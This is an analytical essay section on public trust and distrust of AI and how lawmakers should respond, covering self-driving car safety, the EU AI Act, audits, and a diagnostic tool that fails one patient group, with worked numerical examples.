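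Waiting for a nearly perfect machine can still lead to more deaths. *Governing Robophobia* (Perault and Woods, 2024) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 percent better, would save hundreds of thousands of lives in the United States. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so cars that were 10 percent safer would save about 4,000 lives a year if they replaced every human driver.

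It is hard to know when a car is 10 percent safer, though. At one death per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 27 billion miles before a 10 percent difference in deaths could usually be distinguished from chance. Comparing crashes of all kinds would take only 130 million miles because they are more common, but a car that has fewer crashes may not have fewer fatal ones. A regulator who decides without proof about deaths is partly guessing, but waiting for that proof may take too long.

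Perault and Woods recommend limited trials with close monitoring and published data. They also want companies to weigh a product's benefits as well as its risks, and governments to avoid restricting AI in advance unless its harm clearly exceeds the harm of doing nothing. Perault has an interest in this, as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The trials are a good idea whoever proposes them. But the limit on advance restrictions puts the burden of proof on the people who might be harmed, while companies hold most of the data.

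Sunstein and Gaffe's account of algorithm aversion helps separate the attitudes lawmakers should resist from those they should respect. They trace aversion to a desire for agency, moral or emotional reactions to judgement by algorithms, a belief that human experts know things algorithms don't, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily. Ignorance and unequal forgiveness are poor grounds for a law, since neither is a reason to expect more harm. Human experts do sometimes know more, and researchers can test whether they do. But evidence about accuracy can't refute a desire for a say in a decision, because that desire isn't a factual mistake.

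### Requiring machines and hiding the label

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, asks lawmakers to compare machines with people on six points: how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how easily their decisions can be explained, how easily their failures can be traced, how much they can improve, and who is liable for them. She complains that debates about AI usually dwell on the machine's failures and ignore the human ones. A critic might call an algorithm a black box, for example, even though a doctor can't always say why a scan looks wrong.

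Lobel concludes that the law should sometimes require people to use a machine that has proved safer or fairer, and even forbid them to intervene. Aviation rules already do something similar by letting aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. But aviation has had strict rules for a century, partly because people distrusted early aircraft. The example supports requiring people to use a machine that has passed demanding tests, but it doesn't show that the original distrust was a mistake.

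Lobel also argues that laws meant to protect people from AI can make them more afraid of it. If the law requires a human to make the final decision whenever the stakes are high, people may infer that machines are dangerous. This is plausible, but she presents it as likely without measuring it.

For similar reasons, she opposes a general right to know that a decision or a piece of content came from AI. Perault and Woods describe a study that shows a drawback labels can have. People felt more heard after receiving messages written by AI than messages written by humans, but less heard when they knew AI had written them.

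Disclosure matters more when people may need to challenge a decision. Dwork and Minow (2022) point out in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* that a right to appeal to a human isn't enough if people don't know there is a decision or score to appeal. A bank could tell a loan applicant that an algorithm had scored her and how the algorithm's error rate compares with its loan officers'. She would then have better grounds for trust or distrust than the word "AI" alone.

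### Distrust as evidence

Dwork, a computer scientist, and Minow, a legal scholar, begin with a parent who sends a child to buy milk. The parent may lose trust because the child forgets the milk, which is evidence of unreliability, or because the child keeps the change, which suggests that he is serving his own interests. People can distrust AI for both reasons.

Social media companies, for example, profit from data about what users do on their sites, so they have a financial reason to keep people engaged, even by showing them outrageous posts. A more accurate algorithm might make the problem worse, because it would hold people's attention better. Someone may therefore distrust such a system even if they know how accurate it is.

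An accurate algorithm may also be predicting the wrong thing. Dwork and Minow mention systems that use re-arrest as a measure of reoffending. Suppose that 30 percent of released prisoners reoffend in each of two districts, and that the police catch 60 percent of them in one district and 30 percent in the other. The re-arrest rates would be 18 and 9 percent. An algorithm that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate people from the heavily policed district as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to reoffend. Woods's approach might lead us to use re-arrest to test whether the algorithm outperformed judges, and the algorithm would pass that test despite this error.

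Woods and Lobel would reply that people are biased too. A judge who sees the same arrest records might make the same mistake and add her own prejudices. Faulty data are a good reason to correct the algorithm, but they justify returning to human judgement only if judges would do better. To find out, researchers would need a measure of reoffending that doesn't depend on arrests.

Officials can also use a good tool for the wrong purpose. Dwork and Minow describe tools that were designed to identify detainees who would need extra support after release, but that officials used to decide whom to release. Someone who needs help finding a home isn't necessarily dangerous, so a tool that identifies those who need support could still be bad at identifying who is dangerous.

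Regulation that begins with distrust doesn't have to hold a technology back. According to Dwork and Minow, public distrust of X-rays led to demands for regulation, and X-rays gained widespread trust once there were rules, professional training and standards that took account of their health effects. But Dwork and Minow warn that regulators can stoke fear by exaggerating risks, and that disclosure can cause misunderstandings if people already distrust the institution disclosing the information.

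### Limits that citizens may set

Citizens may have reasons to restrict a machine even if it is more accurate than people. Suppose a program gets 3 percent of disability claims wrong and a panel of officials gets 5 percent wrong. Voters might still prefer the panel, because claimants can speak to it, question its reasoning and see who is responsible. Dwork and Minow note that taking part in a decision makes people feel valued and heard and more willing to accept the result. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, ties the legitimacy of such systems to people's ability to understand decisions, contest them and seek redress.

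However, the panel would decide 200 more claims wrongly in every 10,000 than the program would. Those errors would harm claimants, and the voters who like the idea of a hearing may never need disability benefits themselves. The government may be able to keep most of what voters value without accepting those errors. If the program decided first, and the panel corrected half of the program's errors on appeal without introducing new ones, only 1.5 percent of claims would end up wrongly decided. The case for keeping the panel in sole charge is strongest if voters know how many errors it will cause and this alternative isn't available.

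Public participation can reduce trust. Dwork and Minow cite an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system trusted it less, perhaps because they saw how inaccurate it was. If it really was inaccurate, participating had made them better informed.

### Laws that try to create trust

In 2020 the European Commission called a lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and promised an "ecosystem of trust". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, show how the Commission turned this promise into risk categories. Its proposed AI Act banned uses whose risks it considered unacceptable and required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale. Laux and colleagues object that this equates "trustworthy" with "acceptably risky", and they call the underlying idea of trust "simplistic".

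A system can have acceptable risks without deserving people's trust. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that wrongly stops one payment in 1,000. Its managers may find this acceptable, since their clerks make more mistakes. But if the office ignores complaints, a claimant still has good reason not to trust the program. The Regulatory Review reports that Laux and colleagues think trust in public-sector AI also depends on whether people see government institutions as legitimate and on who designs and uses the systems. They also criticise the proposed Act for leaving developers to assess whether their own systems are trustworthy.

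*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the Act's approach as a sensible division of labour. High-risk systems carry the CE marking, which shows they conform to EU rules, and regulators oversee the certification. The public can rely on the mark instead of examining each system, much as people ride in lifts without checking the cables. This can work if the certifiers are competent and independent. But Dwork and Minow note that outside review won't promote trust if people don't trust the reviewers.

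Certifiers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical measurements can't settle that. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such judgements depend on values, so regulators and others who can legitimately speak for the public interest and fundamental rights should take part in them. An engineer can measure how many false accusations a fraud detector makes, but that measurement doesn't determine how many a government may make to recover a million euros.

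It is also unclear whether law can increase trust at all. *Regulating for trust* (2023), by Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, examines the premise that the right regulatory strategy can shape trust in AI. Guitton and colleagues, who include Tamò-Larrieux, cite it in arguing that trust depends on so many connected factors that it is impossible to influence any one of them. This seems too strong. In the experiments described earlier, a single change to a person's control over a forecast or to the timing of a robot's apology affected how many people relied on a machine. Laws could also affect trust, though perhaps less predictably than experimental treatments.

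A law can also raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, complain that debates about AI are "awash with recipes" for increasing trust, often with little regard for whether that trust would be justified. *Bureaucratic Silences* argues that selective disclosure can give only the appearance of accountability, so a public register might reassure people without helping them challenge a decision.

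A safer aim is to make systems trustworthy and give people honest evidence about them. If a law makes a medical device safer, patients benefit whether or not their opinion of it changes.

### Matching the rule to the source of distrust

Guitton and colleagues think that distrust can be a legitimate reason to consider regulating a technology, depending on the kind of rule politicians have in mind. But they warn that distrust can lead politicians to overlook the technology's benefits, and that politicians who draw attention to the distrust may divide society further. They also worry that prejudice may replace a thorough risk assessment, especially early on. They therefore want policymakers to find out where the distrust comes from and choose a response that addresses it.

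They don't work out which response fits which source. The following table does so, drawing partly on proposals by Lobel and by Dwork and Minow:

| Reason for distrust | A response that fits | A response that misses the point |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes too many mistakes | Testing and safety standards | A statement of the company's values |
| The company profits at users' expense | Limits on what it may do with their data | A test of the system's accuracy |
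| Nobody answers for mistakes | Appeals and liability | A public register with no right of appeal |
| The system will replace workers | Retraining, taxation and social welfare | Labels on AI-generated content |
| People think the system fails more often than it does | A published comparison with the human alternative | A ban |

Europe's rules on genetically modified crops may show what happens when regulation doesn't address the reasons for distrust. A 1996 report recommended better labelling and risk assessment, and its recommendations eventually led to a revised directive in 2001. Guitton and colleagues report that the crops remained highly political for another decade. Many opponents had worried about industrial control of farming, which neither labels nor risk assessments would reduce. The technology was also changing, so this unaddressed worry may not be the only reason the dispute continued.

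### A four-cell test

*Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) uses a grid to classify systems by whether they deserve trust and whether people trust them. Maggetti considers distrust of an untrustworthy system healthy, and wants regulators to reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) includes a similar grid.

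The table below lists suggestions for lawmakers based on this grid. The suggestions combine arguments from this section and earlier ones, and no single source contains the whole scheme.

| | People trust the system | People don't trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| **It deserves trust** | Nothing new, beyond routine monitoring | Evidence and independent audit |
| **It doesn't deserve trust** | Warnings and design duties | Safety rules |

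If people distrust a good system, an outside body can check it and publish the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification, since outsiders can't easily see whether a company has scaled back its internal safeguards. The certificate should address what people doubt. A patient who suspects that an insurer designed a diagnostic app to avoid paying for treatment needs to know how the insurer uses the results, as well as how often the app is right.

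If people trust a bad system, safety rules may still be needed, but people also need protection from their own misplaced trust. Warnings cost little to add, but they worked poorly in the experiments described earlier. Design rules can do more, for example by requiring a car to block automated steering on roads the system can't handle.

Lawmakers rarely know at the start whether a system deserves trust, but public distrust can help them decide where to look. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are faulty, and that people distrust 80 percent of the faulty ones and 40 percent of the sound ones:

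| | Distrusted | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16 | 4 |
| Sound | 32 | 48 |

A distrusted system then has a one in three chance of being faulty, compared with one in 13 for a trusted one. Suppose that restricting a faulty system prevents 10 units of harm, restricting a sound one loses 5 units of benefit, and an audit costs 1 unit and always finds any fault. Restricting all 48 distrusted systems prevents 160 units of harm but loses 160 units of benefit, so the net gain is zero. Auditing them first and restricting only the 16 faulty ones produces a net gain of 112 units. On these numbers, distrust justifies auditing a system but not restricting it without an audit. If people distrusted faulty and sound systems equally often, their distrust wouldn't help a regulator choose which systems to audit first.

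### A diagnostic tool that fails one group

A system may belong in different cells of the grid for different people. Suppose a tool detects a disease from scans and raises as many false alarms as doctors do. Of 10,000 patients with the disease, 9,000 belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, whose scans were rare in the tool's training data.

| Who reads the scans | Cases caught in group A | Cases caught in group B | Total caught |
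|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 85% | 85% | 8,500 |
| The tool | 93% | 60% | 8,970 |
| The tool for group A, doctors for group B | 93% | 85% | 9,220 |

If a hospital used the tool for everyone, the number of missed cases in group B would rise from 150 to 400, even though the tool outperforms doctors overall. Patients in group B would be right to distrust it, and a campaign that persuaded them to trust it would harm them. A lawmaker who looked only at the total might call distrust of the tool irrational. Patients in group A who refused it would be making a mistake if they cared only about accuracy.

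Under this test, the hospital should publish the results of an independent audit for group A, but for group B it needs a safety rule that keeps the tool from replacing a doctor. If patients or doctors in group B's hospitals already trust the tool, the maker should also have to design it to recognise such scans and withhold a verdict.

An ordinary audit might miss the problem. A random sample of 100 patients with the disease would include about 10 from group B, and the tool would catch about six of them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so it couldn't show that the tool was worse than a doctor. If the auditors tested 200 patients from group B and the tool caught 120, they could narrow the range to 53 to 67 percent, but they would need to know which patients belonged to the group. Lobel similarly argues that avoiding exclusion often requires more complete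 data, and that strict privacy rules can cause harms that are easy to overlook.

The right rule also depends on how good the doctors are. Woods cites a study in which algorithms spotted diseases that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients. If doctors caught only 50 percent of cases in group B, the tool would be better than doctors for both groups, and banning it for group B would leave 100 more patients undiagnosed. The tool would still be much worse for group B than for group A, which would be a good reason to require its maker to improve it.

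### Who should have the final say

Maggetti proposes that whether a person or a machine has the final say should depend on which error would do more harm. People should have more authority where a false alarm would be worse, and machines where a missed alarm would be worse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. Maggetti imagines an automated system in his place that acts on the sensor data and begins a retaliatory launch. He also imagines an AI monitor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 that detects the danger but can only advise the operators, who silence it.

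We can express the underlying trade-off as a threshold. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is true, *F* the harm of acting on a false one and *M* the harm of ignoring a true one, acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a real reactor fault would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, the plant should shut down when the chance of a fault is above about 0.1 percent. With missiles, the worse mistake may be acting on a false alarm. If that would do 1,000 times as much harm as failing to retaliate against a real attack, nobody should launch unless they are about 99.9 percent sure the attack is real.

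This threshold determines how much evidence we should require before acting, but not who should weigh it. A machine with a cautious rule could withhold a launch, and a careful operator could shut down a reactor. Maggetti partly assumes the answer in his examples, because he gives the Soviet system a rule that makes it escalate and describes the Chernobyl operators as determined to finish their test. In reality, the operators had disabled automatic shutdown circuits, so a shutdown mechanism they couldn't switch off might have helped without any AI. We also need to ask who judges the evidence better, who can correct a mistake and who will answer for it.

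For the diagnostic tool, suppose that missing the disease does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test. A follow-up is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above about 5 percent. One option is to order a follow-up whenever either the doctor or the tool flags something suspicious. If their errors are independent, together they would catch 94 percent of cases in group B, compared with 60 percent for the tool alone. They would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients, together they would flag 19 percent.

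This benefit disappears if doctors relax when the tool finds nothing, as Skitka's students seem to have done when their aid gave no alert. A doctor should therefore record her own opinion of the scan before seeing the tool's result. The hospital would then have to pay for both the tool and the doctor's reading, and a manager who bought the tool to save money may not want to.

Maggetti wants regulators to encourage "watchful trust", meaning trust that comes with continued oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) similarly wants to build distrust into institutions because human overseers can be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Even an accurate diagnostic tool should be tested regularly, just as honest companies are audited. But Maggetti acknowledges that a system with many overlapping checks may be too complex to keep up with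 AI.

### Individual aversion and public distrust

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, people know what counts as success, can choose a human or an algorithmic forecaster, and bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves. These conditions let researchers identify mistakes, but they exclude most of the issues in debates about regulating AI.

A benefits claimant often can't choose whether an official or an algorithm decides her case. Maggetti points out that opting out of AI in public services is rarely possible and often costly. She may also object to the algorithm because it gives the government more power over her. A more accurate system might increase that power, so proof of its accuracy could strengthen her objection. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes trust between individuals from the social trust that lets people depend on strangers and institutions. He wants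 governments to regulate the organisations that control and use AI, rather than AI itself.

People's attitudes also depend on whom they compare the machine with. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research showing that people who distrust other humans sometimes trust AI more. Someone might want an algorithm to replace a police officer she considers prejudiced and still oppose the police department buying it. An experiment that measured only her choice between the officer and the algorithm would show algorithm appreciation but not her distrust of the department.

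Woods concedes that reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice and fear of "killer robots" probably have different, though overlapping, causes. He groups them to show how widespread the problem is. But if the causes differ, a bias found in forecasting experiments can't establish that a campaign against autonomous weapons is irrational. Its supporters may worry that countries will start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, even if the weapons hit the right targets.

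Protecting jobs needs a separate argument too. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Supporters said it would improve safety and protect the state's 60,000 truckers. The governor vetoed it. Lobel agrees with the veto and argues that lawmakers should first ask whether the trucks are safe, and separately what society owes workers who lose their jobs. This would make both debates more honest. Better safety data will only confirm a driver's fear of being replaced, because that fear doesn't come from misjudging the truck. But a legislature may reasonably slow the change while it prepares help for workers, as long as it doesn't present the delay as a safety measure.

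### Overtrust that nobody complains about

If distrust puts technologies on the political agenda, as Guitton and colleagues argue, lawmakers may overlook the machines that people trust too much. Self-checkouts, the researchers' comparison case, apparently met with neither distrust nor calls for new EU rules. Overtrusting a self-checkout does no serious harm, but a medical chatbot that gave confident wrong answers might also draw no complaints, because its users might never find out that it was wrong.

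In the earlier example with 100 systems, a regulator who looked only at distrusted systems would miss four of the 20 faulty ones. Auditing all 52 trusted systems would cost 52 units and prevent only 40 units of harm. But a fault may do more damage if nobody is watching for it. If each fault in a trusted system did 20 units of harm instead of 10, the audits would prevent 80 units and be worth their cost.

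Regulators can look for overtrust without waiting for complaints. Maggetti suggests periodic "trust audits" to check whether people's trust in AI still matches how trustworthy it is. Regulators could also require companies to report near misses and signs of misuse, such as the strikeouts for inattentive driving that Tesla recorded before George McGee's crash. These records are more useful here than customer satisfaction surveys because they show what users do.

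A person who overtrusts a machine has misjudged its risk, so her satisfaction with it doesn't show that she has accepted that risk. The objection that restricting a product its users like is paternalistic has force when they understand the risk and accept it for themselves. Overtrust can also harm people who had no say in it, such as Naibel Benavides Leon, who died when McGee crashed while trusting Autopilot too much.
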